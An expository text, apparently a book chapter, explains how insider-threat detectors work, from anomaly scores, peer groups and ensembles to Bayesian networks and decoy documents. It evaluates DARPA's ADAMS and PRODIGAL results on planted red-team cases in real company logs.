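A recurrent neural network reads events one at a time and, without needing a fixed list of states, updates a set of numbers that summarizes what it has read so far. It then gives a probability for each possible next event. An event's score is the negative natural log of its probability. For example, if the network gives file copying a probability of 0.6 and log deletion a probability of 0.001 after someone plugs in a drive, copying would score about 0.5 and deletion about 6.9. A transformer can do the same task, but it relates each event directly to all the earlier ones in its window, which makes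 it easier to connect a download at 9 a.m. with an email at 5 p.m.

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input instead of predicting what comes next. The network squeezes a day's features, or a sequence of events, into a much smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. To do this well, it has to learn which features usually go together. The score is the reconstruction error:

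$$A(x)=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$$

Suppose emails sent and attachments sent, each on a scale from 0 to 1, almost always rise and fall together. An autoencoder that can store only one number would learn to store their common level. It would rebuild a day with values of 0.8 and 0.8 perfectly, but it would rebuild a day with values of 0.1 and 0.9 as 0.5 and 0.5, giving an error of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.

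A high error may come from an unpredictable job. An honest support technician who works on a different machine every hour will be harder to predict than an accounts clerk. Comparing each person's error with their usual error helps, but again risks missing an insider whose behavior changes slowly. A large network trained on data that include months of theft may also learn to predict or rebuild the theft as accurately as everything else.

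### Finding peer groups in a graph

The engineer's percentile fell from 97 to 56 when the detector compared her with field engineers instead of the whole company, so the result depends heavily on who is in her peer group. The simplest way to define peer groups is to use the company directory, but it may be out of date, and people in the same department can have very different jobs.

Graph methods group people by their behavior. Each person is a point, and links connect people who email one another, use the same printer or visit the same websites. In PRODIGAL's method, every point starts as its own community. The program scores the links, merges the communities joined by the highest-scoring links, and repeats this on the merged communities until the scores settle.

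One common scoring rule, modularity, compares the number of links between two communities with the number expected by chance. If the graph has *m* links, and communities A and B have *d*ₐ and *d*ᵦ link ends, the expected number is *d*ₐ*d*ᵦ/2*m*. With 1,000 links in the graph and 40 and 50 link ends in the two communities, the expected number is about one, so merging them makes sense if there are 12 links between them.

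The graph can also help detect insiders who work together. Young and colleagues describe planted cases in which three employees divided a theft among themselves, so that no one person's activity stood out much. To catch such cases, one PRODIGAL detector adds up the file activity of a user and everyone that user exchanges instant messages with. But if three thieves mostly communicate with one another, a graph method may place them in a small peer group of their own, where each looks normal compared with the other two.

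### Combining the detectors

PRODIGAL had about 40 detectors, but an analyst needs one list. Scores from different methods differ in meaning and range, as Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues explain in *Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores* (2011). One detector's scores may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 5 to 5,000, so simply averaging the raw scores would not work. PRODIGAL therefore stored normalized scores and ranks alongside the raw scores.

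The team couldn't choose the best detector either, because it had no answers to check against when it produced the ranking. It used a method from Schubert, Wojdanowski and colleagues (2012), in *On Evaluation of Outlier Rankings and Outlier Scores*, that needs no ground truth. The example below uses invented scores from three detectors for six user-days.

| User-day | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C | Consensus |
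|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The program first builds a consensus from each detector's top cases. PRODIGAL took the top 1%, but here the program takes only each detector's highest-scoring day, which is day 1 for A and C and day 2 for B. Those days get a 1 and the others get a 0.

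The ensemble starts with the detector whose scores correlate most strongly with the consensus. Here that is A, with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.75 for B and 0.38 for C.

The program next tests the detector least correlated with the current ensemble, on the theory that dissimilar detectors make different mistakes. This is B, whose correlation with A is 0.46, compared with 0.57 for C. Averaging A and B raises the correlation with the consensus from 0.93 to 0.98, so the program keeps B. Adding C would lower it to 0.92, so the program discards C. With more detectors, it would continue until it had accepted or rejected each one. The final ranking puts day 2 first, with an average score of 0.7, and day 1 second, with 0.6.

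The weakness of this procedure is that the detectors' consensus may be wrong. If the theft happened on day 3, the program has discarded the only detector that flagged it. In the ADAMS tests, the ensemble usually came close to matching the month's best single detector, but usually excluded that detector.

The result is still a ranking of days, but employers investigate people. If an employer ranks people by their most suspicious day, those who work more days have more chances to appear near the top. Suppose each innocent day has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the top of the list, independently of the others. Someone who worked 22 days that month would have about a 2.2% chance of appearing there, and someone who worked 5 days about 0.5%. Scoring whole months avoids this, but can hide one suspicious day among 21 ordinary ones.

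The ranking can also arrive late. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that, for a month of data on a server with 40 processors, loading the records took up to 10 days, computing features up to 2 days and running the detectors up to 7 days. An employee who took files shortly before resigning could have left before the ranking was ready. A version of PRODIGAL for security staff updated its scores weekly, using the most recent four weeks as the baseline.

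### Learning from labeled insiders

Unlike the methods described so far, a supervised classifier needs examples of malicious insiders. It learns from records labeled malicious or innocent, so it can learn which differences matter, whereas an anomaly detector treats all kinds of unusual behavior alike. If past thieves copied files to drives but rarely changed their printing habits, a classifier can learn to ignore printing.

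Labels are hard to get, since a company may know of only two or three past cases, or none. A classifier trained on those cases may also miss a new method of theft, which an anomaly detector could still flag if the theft left unusual traces.

Some researchers use synthetic data, where labels are plentiful. Noever (2019), in *Classifier Suites for Insider Threat Detection*, trained 88 classifiers on records that CERT had generated for an invented company. Each record summarized one employee's month with 17 features, such as weekend activity and the emotional tone of emails, and had one of five labels: benign, departed, thief, leaker or saboteur. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, did best, and some versions were over 98% accurate on artificially balanced data.

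Noever balanced the data because a classifier can otherwise achieve high accuracy by labeling everyone innocent. But balancing changes the meaning of the output. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of malicious and innocent records gives an employee a 95% probability of being malicious. That is equivalent to odds of 19 to 1, but it assumes that half the population is malicious. If the true base rate is 0.2%, multiplying the odds by 0.002/0.998 lowers the probability to about 3.7%.

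One-class classification tries to draw a boundary around normal behavior using only, or almost only, normal examples. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) states the goal as missing as few anomalies as possible at a chosen false alarm rate. Strictly, the training data must contain no insiders, but no company can be certain of that. Friedland and colleagues therefore ran their ADAMS tests on unlabeled data that might include some of the planted activity.

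### What a high score asserts

A high score from an anomaly detector means that a record is unusual for the chosen features, comparison group and period. The engineer's 300 files are extreme compared with her own past but ordinary compared with her colleagues' files, and both results are correct.

In a company with no malicious insiders, the most unusual of 150,000 user-days would still rank first, and its rank would not show whether it was far stranger than the rest or only slightly stranger. A score that combines a hundred features also does not by itself show which of them made the day unusual, which is one reason the PRODIGAL team worked on explanations for analysts.

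The calculation doesn't include harm or intent. Friedland and colleagues define an anomaly as a record with low density, whether or not a specialist would find it interesting.

A low score doesn't prove that someone is innocent, since a salesman's record may look normal on the day he exports his customer list for a rival.

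## How well did DARPA's ADAMS program find planted insiders in real company data?

In October 2012, testers hid two invented conspiracies in the real computer records of a company with about 5,500 employees. A detector built for ADAMS ranked a day of activity by a member of each conspiracy in the top 20 of roughly 150,000 user-days. It ranked most of the conspirators' other days below 1,000th. In some later months, even the best detector did much worse overall.

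### Why DARPA started ADAMS

DARPA invited proposals for Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS) in 2010, after two trusted people did great harm. In November 2009 an Army psychiatrist shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, and in 2010 WikiLeaks published files that Chelsea Manning had copied. Rand Waltzman, who managed the program, asked why nobody had spotted the spies beforehand. The press reported that the program cost about $35 million.

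The research covered only behavior that shows up in computer use, a narrower problem than these events suggest. None of the invented test cases involved a shooting.

Work ran from 2011 to 2016, according to Reardon, Goldberg and Phillips (2017) in *Proactive Detection of Insider Threats with Graph Analysis and Learning (PRODIGAL)*. PRODIGAL is the best documented of the ADAMS systems. SAIC led the team until the company split in 2013, when Leidos took over. The team's four universities were Georgia Tech, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Massachusetts. The University of Maryland and the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) had their own projects.

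The company's records weren't ready at first, so the PRODIGAL team practiced on public data from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They added fictional cheaters to the data, including people who secretly ran several accounts. One detector found 67 of 103 cloned accounts. Monthly tests on the company's records began in late summer 2012.

### How the testers planted an insider

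The company is anonymous, though *Final Report for the DARPA ADAMS Project* (Subrahmanian, 2015) describes the supplier of the data as a major defense contractor. The company monitored its staff with SureView, a commercial program from Raytheon.

An independent red team led by CERT invented the malicious activity. For each case, the team wrote a story and looked for real employees whose normal activity suited the roles. It then wrote the log events the story would have produced and added them to those employees' records for particular days. The team planted up to five cases a month and often reused a story with different people or details.

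The PRODIGAL researchers didn't learn how many cases each month's data contained or who was involved until after they had produced their rankings. The red team designed the cases without detailed knowledge of the detectors, so it couldn't easily tailor the cases to be caught or missed.

In one story, an employee who fears a layoff plants code that will go off unless he disables it. In another, a software developer secretly pays a Chinese company to do his job while he surfs the web. In a third, a disgruntled employee logs on to her manager's computer and visits questionable websites. Reardon and colleagues also list three harmless cases: an assistant organizing a farewell lunch, executives adding a golf outing to a planning meeting, and an employee emailing research articles to a personal account to read at home.

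The planted activity was small. Young and colleagues report that one of the October plots added 527 events to three people's records over 22 user-days, or about 24 events per user-day on top of the usual 1,000 or so.

The red team added activity to an employee's record without removing any ordinary work, although a real thief would have to take time away from that work. An extra 24 events would barely change a day's total, but they could stand out in a rare category such as copying to removable drives. A real saboteur might also become withdrawn or quarrelsome for months beforehand. Because the employee had no part in the plot, their record would show no related change unless the red team wrote one into the story.

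A detector got credit for flagging a person on a day with planted activity, but flagging the same person on any other day counted as a false positive. This scoring probably understates a detector's practical value, since an analyst who investigated an insider because of a flag on the wrong day might still find the planted activity.

### The first two months

Senator and colleagues ran 484 experiments on the data for September and October 2012. September had 13 planted users with malicious activity on 98 user-days, and October had 6 with activity on 44. Of these 19 people, 18 belonged to groups of three who were stealing intellectual property to start their own company, and the other was evading the monitoring software.

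The table shows how many planted user-days some of the detectors placed in the top 50, 500 and 5,000. Classifier-adjusted density estimation appears twice for September because the team ran it with different comparisons. The file indicator looks for unusual use of files and removable drives. The Ambitious Leader detector looks for someone recruiting colleagues to help steal intellectual property, which happened to be close to the planted plot.

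| Detector | Top 50 | Top 500 | Top 5,000 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **September (98 planted user-days)** | | | | |
| Classifier-adjusted density, against the user's own days | 2 | 3 | 72 | 0.970 |
| Classifier-adjusted density, against all users that day | 2 | 20 | 57 | 0.863 |
| File indicator | 0 | 17 | 54 | 0.881 |
| Ambitious Leader | 9 | 43 | 48 | 0.806 |
| **October (44 planted user-days)** | | | | |
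| Classifier-adjusted density, against the user's own days | 2 | 5 | 37 | 0.979 |
| File indicator | 0 | 2 | 31 | 0.874 |
| Ambitious Leader | 6 | 12 | 15 | 0.789 |

The detector with the highest AUC was a poor choice for an analyst with time to review only 500 user-days. In September, that analyst would have seen 3 planted days using it and 43 using the Ambitious Leader detector.

An AUC of 0.970 means that, on average, 3% of innocent user-days rank above a planted one, or about 4,500 in a set of 150,000 user-days. The detector ranked nearly all the planted activity in the upper part of the list, but little of it at the top. The Ambitious Leader detector ranked almost half the planted days near the top and did no better than chance on many of the others. It ignored 33 of the 98 planted days because they didn't fit its target pattern.

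AUC and the top-100 count disagreed even more for a detector that looked for outliers in pairs of features. In September its AUC was 0.301, far worse than chance, yet its top 100 contained five planted targets. The detector returned only its highest-confidence cases, so its AUC mostly reflected cases it had not ranked.

Senator and colleagues also highlight a lift of 65 in the top 50 user-days. At September's base rate of about 0.065%, that is roughly two planted days out of 50. This is far better than picking days at random, but an analyst would still spend nearly all their time on days without planted activity.

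Some detectors scored a person's whole month instead of each day. Their top-500 counts aren't directly comparable with those of user-day detectors, because 500 is 9% of about 5,500 people but only 0.3% of 150,000 user-days. One method that scored whole months placed 12 of September's 13 planted users in its top 500 but none in its top 100. Its AUC was 0.970, the same as the best user-day detector's.

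The highest AUC in the study, 0.981, also came from a user-month method, which repeatedly splits the data into random halves. It ranked October's six conspirators at 30, 90, 100, 138, 166 and 228. A method based on short sequences of events had an AUC of only 0.694 because it ranked four of the six below 1,700, but it ranked the other two at 31 and 65. Despite the large difference in AUC, an analyst working down either list would have reached the first conspirator after about 30 innocent people. The first conspirator on each list belonged to a different plot, so using both lists would have given the analyst a lead on each plot.

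Without their weaker features, the detectors' AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.793, but this result also seems to come from September's data, when 12 of the 13 planted users were carrying out the same kind of plot. The weaker features helped to detect that plot but may matter less for others.

### Sixteen months of different plots

The longer study by Goldberg and colleagues is a better test of whether the methods work on unfamiliar plots. It covered 16 months of data between September 2012 and February 2014, with 54 instances of 28 scenarios. The table gives the results for half of those months. The ensemble is the combination of detectors that PRODIGAL built automatically, without access to the answers.

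| Month | Ensemble AUC | Best single detector | Its AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | 0.897 | Classifier-adjusted density | 0.970 |
| October 2012 | 0.932 | Classifier-adjusted density | 0.980 |
| November 2012 | 0.754 | File indicator | 0.790 |
| February 2013 | 0.763 | Gaussian mixtures | 0.779 |
| March 2013 | 0.885 | Isolation forest | 0.896 |
| May 2013 | 0.847 | Pseudo-likelihood density | 0.972 |
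| November 2013 | 0.848 | Random halves | 0.846 |
| February 2014 | 0.847 | Outliers in pairs of features | 0.978 |

The ensemble's AUC ranged from about 0.75 to 0.93. Its worst month was November 2012, when no single detector scored above 0.79. The plots that month involved secretly encrypted files, planted code and an employee misusing a colleague's machine. One detector had scored 0.98 in October, when the plots involved groups copying large numbers of files, but it lost its advantage when the plots changed.

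The best detector changed from month to month. Twelve detectors came first at least once, counting different versions of the same method separately, and none did so more than three times. Pseudo-likelihood density estimation did very well in May 2013, but over all 16 months it averaged only 85% of the ensemble's AUC. The February 2014 winner scored only the user-days it flagged as anomalous, and Goldberg and colleagues question whether its AUC means much.

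An employer couldn't have known in advance that these detectors would do best, which is the main argument for the ensemble. Goldberg and colleagues report that the ensemble's AUC was within 5% of the best detector's. That is a good result for a method that learned without labeled examples, but a 5% gap can still put many more innocent days above a planted one. If the best detector has an AUC of 0.90 and the ensemble has 0.855, the average share of innocent days ranked above a planted day rises from 10% to 14.5%, or by about 6,750 days in a list of 150,000.

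Some evidence suggests that the ensemble wasn't tuned to the early plots. Its average AUC was 0.85 over both the first eight months and the last eight, even though the last eight included 15 new scenarios. However, the researchers revised their detectors between publications, after receiving the answers for the early months, so those months were no longer a blind test. The ensemble's score for October 2012 rose from 0.888 in the 2014 paper to 0.932 in the 2017 paper, while its score for January 2013 fell from 0.901 to 0.859. Because the changes went in both directions, they don't suggest that the team was simply improving its scores in hindsight.

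Results varied even when the red team reused a plot within the same month. In May 2013 it twice planted an employee who took emails and files before leaving the company, and the ensemble's AUC was 0.85 for one and 1.00 for the other. In June it planted three employees who stole documents by taking screenshots, and the AUCs were 0.81, 0.93 and 0.99. The red team varied the details of each plot, and the employees it chose had different working habits. With so few repeats, it is hard to tell how much each difference mattered.

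### Finding the first conspirator

Goldberg and colleagues argue that flagging one conspirator on a single day can expose a whole group, because an analyst can then look at whom that person talks to and what files they share.

The October 2012 plots are their main example. In each, the three conspirators communicated as little as possible. The planted events made up only about 0.5% to 0.6% of their activity that month, but the detector could detect a surge in file use over five consecutive days. The first conspirator in one plot ranked 17th of about 150,000 user-days, and the first in the other ranked 13th.

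In April 2013 the red team planted a very different case, in which an employee used an inappropriate relationship with a colleague to influence the award of a catering contract. The case consisted of 228 events, mainly emails, text messages and running programs. A day from it ranked first in the month.

These results are impressive, but they come from the best detector in each month, which the team could identify only after seeing the answers. The scores also measure only how well the detectors ranked user-days. They don't show whether an analyst given the 13th user-day would have recognized it as theft, or how many innocent employees the analyst would have investigated first.

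Reardon and colleagues report that in 85% of planted cases, the highest-ranked malicious day had a lift above 10. At the program's overall base rate of 0.08% of user-days, that day would fall roughly within the first 125 user-days on the ranked list. An analyst who could check 125 user-days a month would have a chance of noticing most of the plots, though nearly everything else on the list would be innocent work.

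### From suspicious days to suspicious people

Reardon and colleagues also tried to find people who repeatedly looked unusual. They flagged anyone who placed above a chosen rank on a chosen number of days in a month. They tested about 300 combinations of rank and number of days on 21 months of the ensemble's rankings.

The most successful rule flagged people with four days in the month's top 10, and its average lift was 114.5. That average appears to come from catching one person. In one month, a similar rule flagged only one employee, a planted system administrator stealing a classified document. The lift was about 1,375 because the rule's only flag was correct and few of that month's more than 4,000 employees were planted users. Dividing 1,375 by 12 gives 114.6, which suggests that the top rule had one such month and caught nobody in the other 11.

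A broader rule, which flagged employees with one day in the top 50, was much less informative. Those employees were only about twice as likely to be planted insiders as employees in general.

For each scenario, Reardon and colleagues report the lift of the best-performing rule. The harmless scenario in which an employee emailed research articles home had a lift of 23, higher than 24 of the 33 scenarios that involved wrongdoing. Sending documents to a personal account looks much like theft in a log.

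The worst result was for a foreign intelligence service's recruit who worked irregularly and avoided email, removable drives and printing. In the scenario, he panics when his employer announces a polygraph test, accidentally takes a large number of documents, and resigns. Even the best rule had a lift of 0.86 on this case, slightly worse than choosing employees at random. The red team had designed him to be hard to find, but his last days at work should have left plenty of evidence.

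### The alarms nobody could check

Most of the entries at the top of PRODIGAL's lists were not planted, and the researchers had no reliable way to tell what they were. In October 2012, for example, 48 of the top 50 user-days from the detector with an AUC of 0.979 had nothing to do with the red team. The researchers presumed the real employees innocent, so they scored these days as false alarms, though some could have been careless mistakes, policy violations or real thefts.

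Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that without ground truth for the real records, they "cannot measure the true precision, recall, or false alarm rate". They could measure only how well the detectors found the red team's cases.

The published counts are enough to calculate precision and recall on the planted cases. In the September 2012 data, an analyst who reviewed the top 5,000 user-days ranked by the detector with an AUC of 0.970 would have found 73% of the planted ones, with a precision of 1.4%. Reardon and colleagues say that such measures gave little insight because planted cases were so rare, and that the false positive rate was exceptionally high. They preferred AUC and lift, which are reasonable for comparing detectors. But an employer deciding whether to use one needs to know how many people it would have to investigate for each insider found. The planted cases give only a rough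 idea of that number because the red team chose how many to plant.

The researchers noticed that many of the employees who repeatedly reached the top 20 seemed to do jobs that security staff consider high-risk, such as system administration. The rankings may have drawn attention to people who could do a lot of damage, or administrators' ordinary work may look odd in a log. Either way, an employer would learn little from a list of mostly administrators, because it could already identify them from the staff directory.

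All the data came from one company over about two years, so the ADAMS results can't show how the detectors would perform at an employer with more varied work, or one whose staff work mostly on systems that SureView doesn't monitor.

### What the other teams found

The University of Maryland team had less success with the company's data, and Subrahmanian gives no detection figures for it. He explains that only US personnel could work on the data, and only at the company's site, which limited what his team could do.

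His team did better on synthetic data that CERT had generated for an invented organization. They first looked for people whose overall behavior differed from everyone else's, but this worked poorly, and they concluded that such differences were not a good sign of malice. Their second system looked for changes in a person's own behavior and combined them with possible causes of trouble, such as a recent dismissal, a family illness or a conflict at work.

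The second system found 32 of 37 planted incidents in four datasets. It raised many more false alarms per incident found when there were few incidents to find. Across the three datasets with two or three incidents each, it named 87 suspects and found 6 of the 7 incidents. In the fourth, which had 30 incidents, it named 75 suspects and found 26.

Subrahmanian calls it a major flaw that neither the company data nor the synthetic data contained real malicious users. To address this, his team paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to play a game about working in a secure facility. In each of 35 rounds, the 795 players chose from 13 actions, such as fetching a confidential document, printing it or saving it to a USB drive. All players had several topics to research, and the malicious ones were also told to smuggle out information on a secret topic without getting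 caught.

Malicious players sent information out of the organization by one route an average of 2.92 times, compared with 0.68 for other players. They were also inactive less often and fetched more sensitive documents. They saved slightly more to USB drives, but the difference was not statistically significant, which is a reason not to rely on removable drives alone to detect insiders.

The game improves on scripted cases because the players chose their own methods. But their employer was imaginary, and they risked nothing by getting caught. The researchers had also told them to steal, so the largest difference, that they sent more information out, mostly shows that they followed instructions. The number of malicious players is also unclear. Subrahmanian says they made up less than 1% of the 795, which would be at most seven people, but no group that small could average the 2.225 saves to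 USB drives that he reports.

PARC's researchers studied, among other things, computer activity associated with quitting. An employer knows who has quit, so this avoids the problem of missing ground truth. But most people who leave a job have stolen nothing, so even a detector that predicted departures perfectly would not identify the few who had.

The Maryland team did find one group of real people known to have caused harm, vandals on Wikipedia. Using the timing and sequence of edits, its software told vandals from ordinary editors with about 88% accuracy, which rose to over 92% when the researchers added features from existing anti-vandalism tools. Vandals made up about half of the roughly 30,000 users in that test, so the software had many examples to learn from and false alarms mattered much less. If the same software flagged 8% of innocent people at the company in the ADAMS tests, it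 would wrongly flag about 440 of the 5,500 employees.

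## Can a program recognize a motive or a plan instead of an oddity?

In the ADAMS tests, an employee who emailed research articles home was easier to find than most of the planted wrongdoers, because anomaly detectors measure how unusual an act is, not its purpose. Researchers have tried to infer purpose by searching for activity that matches malicious plans described in advance, considering a person's activity together with their circumstances, leaving bait that no honest task requires, and asking language models to interpret the logs.

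Recognizing a plan requires the term that anomaly detectors leave out, the probability of a record given malicious intent. It depends on what the person is plotting:

$$P(x\mid I=1)=\sum_s P(s\mid I=1)\,P(x\mid s)$$

Here *s* is a malicious plan, such as stealing designs to start a company. Nobody has enough real cases to estimate the whole sum, but a scenario detector, which looks for one pattern of malicious conduct, is a rough substitute for one of its terms.

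### From a spy's stages to a detector

The retired intelligence officer who advised the PRODIGAL team sorted malicious activity by three goals and five stages, which Young and colleagues combined in a grid.

| Stage | Destruction | Misuse or corruption | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Look for vulnerabilities | Look for a way in | Find out where the data is |
| Experimentation | Try inserting something | Try changing something | Try opening the data |
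| Exploitation | None | None | Gather the data |
| Execution | Plant malware | Modify data | Take the data out |
| Escape and evasion | Shift blame | Falsify the books | Disguise the movement |

The team derived features from this grid. The number of different files an employee opens might rise when they are looking for data, and their ratio of web uploads to downloads might rise when they are taking it out. These features don't capture the employee's goal, because an upload is counted the same way whatever the reason for it. Scenario detectors are meant to recover the goal by requiring a particular combination of features, often from a particular kind of employee.

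The Saboteur detector, which Young and colleagues described in 2014, selects people who do technical work and are either openly hostile or talking to fewer and fewer colleagues. It then looks for unusual access to sensitive files and for acts such as altering logs or trying to disable the monitoring software. The Fraudster detector concentrates on non-technical staff under personal stress. It counts a series of days with early logins and late logouts as one sign of anxiety, though an approaching deadline would produce the same pattern.

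The Ambitious Leader detector has to consider the recruiter and the recruits together, because each of them takes only a few files. Young and colleagues give these steps:

1. Keep only user-days with enough file activity.
2. For each user, add up the file activity of everyone with whom that user exchanges instant messages.
3. Add the user's own activity, then convert the totals to ratios, such as distinct files divided by all file events, so that large and small circles are comparable.
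4. Find the users whose file types suggest a manager's work, and score each user-day against this group.
5. Count phrases in the instant messages that fit the plot.
6. Combine this count with the anomaly score.

Suppose a leader opens 10 distinct files in 40 file events, a ratio of 0.25, while two recruits each open 45 distinct files in 80 events. Together, the three open 100 distinct files in 200 events, a ratio of 0.5. If the usual ratio for a manager's circle is 0.2, the circle's ratio stands out even though the leader's own hardly does.

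Only the fifth step uses direct evidence of what the group wants. The other steps describe an arrangement of people and files that would also occur if a manager were preparing a bid with two colleagues.

### Why the general ensemble usually won

October 2012 is a good test of whether describing a plan more exactly helps, because all the planted thieves worked in groups. PRODIGAL had a general detector for thieves of intellectual property as well as the more exact Ambitious Leader detector. Each placed 15 of the 44 planted user-days in its top 5,000. The Ambitious Leader detector had 12 of its 15 in the top 500, while the general detector had none there. The general detector still had the higher AUC, 0.839 against 0.789.

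Goldberg and colleagues later made a broader comparison over about 40 planted cases. For each case, they chose the scenario detector that seemed most relevant to the plot and compared its AUC with that of the ensemble, which had no information about the plot. The ensemble averaged 0.87 and the chosen detectors about 0.73. The ensemble scored higher in 36 of the 40 cases listed, tied in one and scored lower in three.

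| Scenario detector | Cases | Its average AUC | Ensemble's average AUC on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious Leader | 7 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Thief of intellectual property | 12 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Fraudster | 13 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Saboteur | 7 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Careless user | 1 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Part of the explanation is the measure. Goldberg and colleagues found that a scenario detector typically scores a few of the best-matching days very well, often better than the ensemble does, and then drops off rapidly on the rest. If a detector ranks a share *m* of the planted days at the very top and the others no better than chance, then

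$$\text{AUC}\approx m+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-m)$$

With *m* at one half, the AUC is 0.75, close to the scenario detectors' average. Such a detector could give an analyst an excellent first lead in every case and still have a lower AUC than the ensemble. Goldberg and colleagues saw this pattern when they reviewed individual cases, but they didn't publish the rankings, so it isn't clear how often the scenario detectors would have outperformed the ensemble on the top 50 or 500 days.

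Poor matches between detector and plot also lowered the scores. For a plot about selling login credentials, the most relevant detector was Ambitious Leader, which scored 0.62. Even a well-matched detector could be inconsistent. On the three screenshot thefts of June 2013, the detector for thieves scored 0.98 on one and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, on the other two. It was designed around copied files, so it may have had little relevant data when the thief took screenshots. The ensemble did much better on those two thefts, probably because it drew on many kinds of activity.

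When Young and colleagues removed the scenario detectors, the ensemble's AUC did not change substantially. The selection procedure had included none of them in the final average, although they influenced which other detectors it chose. An equal-weight average is a poor way to use a detector that raises no alert on most days but is right on a few. It would be better to give the analyst the top few names from each scenario detector separately, alongside the ensemble's list.

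### Combining circumstances with conduct

Scenario detectors use little information about the person, but Bayesian networks can include more. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows link variables. Each variable has a table showing how likely each of its values is, given the values of the variables that point to it.

A very small network might have three variables. An arrow runs from *S*, a serious stressor such as debt, to *I*, malicious intent, and another runs from *I* to *R*, breaking security rules. Suppose that malicious intent is present in 0.2% of stressed employees and 0.05% of others. Suppose also that 60% of malicious insiders break the rules in a given year, compared with 5% of innocent employees. For someone with both signs,

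$$P(I=1\mid S=1,R=1)=\frac{0.002\times0.6}{0.002\times0.6+0.998\times0.05}\approx 2.3\%$$

If one employee in five is stressed, the base rate is 0.08%, so the two signs together make malice nearly 30 times as likely.

The result depends on numbers that are hard to find. If 2% of stressed employees had malicious intent instead of 0.2%, the result would be about 20%. It also depends on the network's arrows, which here connect stress to rule-breaking only through malice. If stress also makes innocent people careless, so that 15% of stressed innocent employees break the rules, the result falls to 0.8%.

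Axelrad, Sticha and colleagues (2013), in *A Bayesian Network Model for Predicting Insider Threats*, built a much larger network with ADAMS funding. They began with 83 variables and ranked them by how well each seemed to predict "degree of interest", their term for a person's relative risk of attacking. They used published correlations where they could find them. Otherwise, two of the researchers estimated the correlations by comparing the variables with similar ones and settled their differences by discussion. They assigned environmental stress a correlation of 0.15 with degree of interest, hostility 0.20 and breaking the organization's rules 0.35.

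These correlations can't directly replace the invented numbers in the small example. With a base rate of 0.08% and one employee in five under stress, the correlation between stress and malice would be only about 0.06 even if every malicious insider were stressed. A correlation of 0.15 makes sense for a graded risk score, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular employee is malicious.

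Another difficulty is that eight variables with five levels each have 390,625 combinations, too many for anyone to estimate a separate probability for each from data on real attackers. Axelrad and colleagues split the variables into two groups of four, each with only 625 combinations, and added the subtotals. This makes the calculation manageable by assuming that the variables' contributions simply add together.

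The researchers tested the network with a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, keeping 486 sets of answers. The survey could not measure degree of interest, so they tested whether personality, stress and job satisfaction predicted ordinary misconduct at work, rated on a five-level scale. The revised network chose the wrong level for 65% of people on misconduct toward colleagues and 62% on misconduct toward the organization, a modest improvement on the 80% error rate expected from random guessing. The survey also measured misconduct indirectly. To avoid asking people to confess, it asked what proportion of their coworkers would do each thing, assuming that people think others behave as they do.

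The survey also showed that values taken from the literature can differ greatly from those in a new sample. The strength of the link between conscientiousness and misconduct toward the organization was −0.52 in the literature and −0.15 in the survey. Among these ordinary respondents, stress was associated with lower job satisfaction, which was associated with more misconduct. The three-variable example left out this innocent route from stress to rule-breaking.

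An employer would also need to enter data about real employees into the network. *Identifying at-risk employees*, which describes another model based on psychological and social signs, points out that managers often fail to recognize or record these signs. A blank entry may therefore mean only that nobody recorded them.

One advantage of a network over an anomaly score is that its assumptions are visible. An investigator can add an innocent cause or adjust a doubtful number and see how much the answer changes. The three-variable example suggests it would often change a lot.

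### Decoys that no honest task requires

Decoy documents, which look valuable but have no legitimate use, avoid much of this guesswork. On a personal computer, the owner knows which files are decoys, so opening one suggests a masquerader, somebody other than the owner, is at the keyboard. Researchers at Columbia University built a sensor that reports any action that loads a decoy into memory, such as reading, copying or zipping it. In their user studies, decoys exposed every masquerader within 10 minutes, and more than 40% within the first minute.

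The Columbia researchers had previously tried to recognize masqueraders by how they searched. In *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search-Behavior Modeling Approach*, they grouped commands and applications into types of activity, so that the model could learn how a person searches instead of which commands they type. In their tests, search profiling eventually detected all the masquerade attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.12%. At that rate, software that judged each of 5,500 employees once a day would produce about 62 false alarms daily. *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011) cites high false positive rates in earlier work on profiling as a reason to try decoys.

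Decoys are less likely to catch a traitor. In *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues proposed them as traps for insiders who try to steal and use sensitive information, and hoped that bogus documents would also make the real ones harder to identify. But the user studies tested people exploring somebody else's files. A salesman who exports the customer list he uses every day doesn't need to explore and may never come across a decoy. An engineer who knows her project well may recognize a false design or ignore a folder she has never needed.

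The other weakness of decoy files is that they also attract honest employees. A file called "planned layoffs" would tempt a thief, but also people worried about their jobs. Suppose 1 employee in 1,000 is malicious, and 30% of malicious insiders open a decoy in a given month. If only 0.1% of innocent employees do the same, someone who opens one has about a 23% chance of being malicious, which is far better than most detectors achieve. If 1% of innocent employees open one out of curiosity, the chance drops to about 3%. A duller file name would tempt fewer of them, but probably fewer thieves too. Backup programs and virus scanners also read files, so the sensor has to ignore them without making it easy for a thief to copy everything unnoticed.

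An employer can reduce the ambiguity by setting a trap that takes more than one act to trigger, such as a decoy file containing a false password. Curiosity might explain opening the file, but it is a weaker explanation for trying the password on a restricted server, and weaker still for emailing the file to a competitor.

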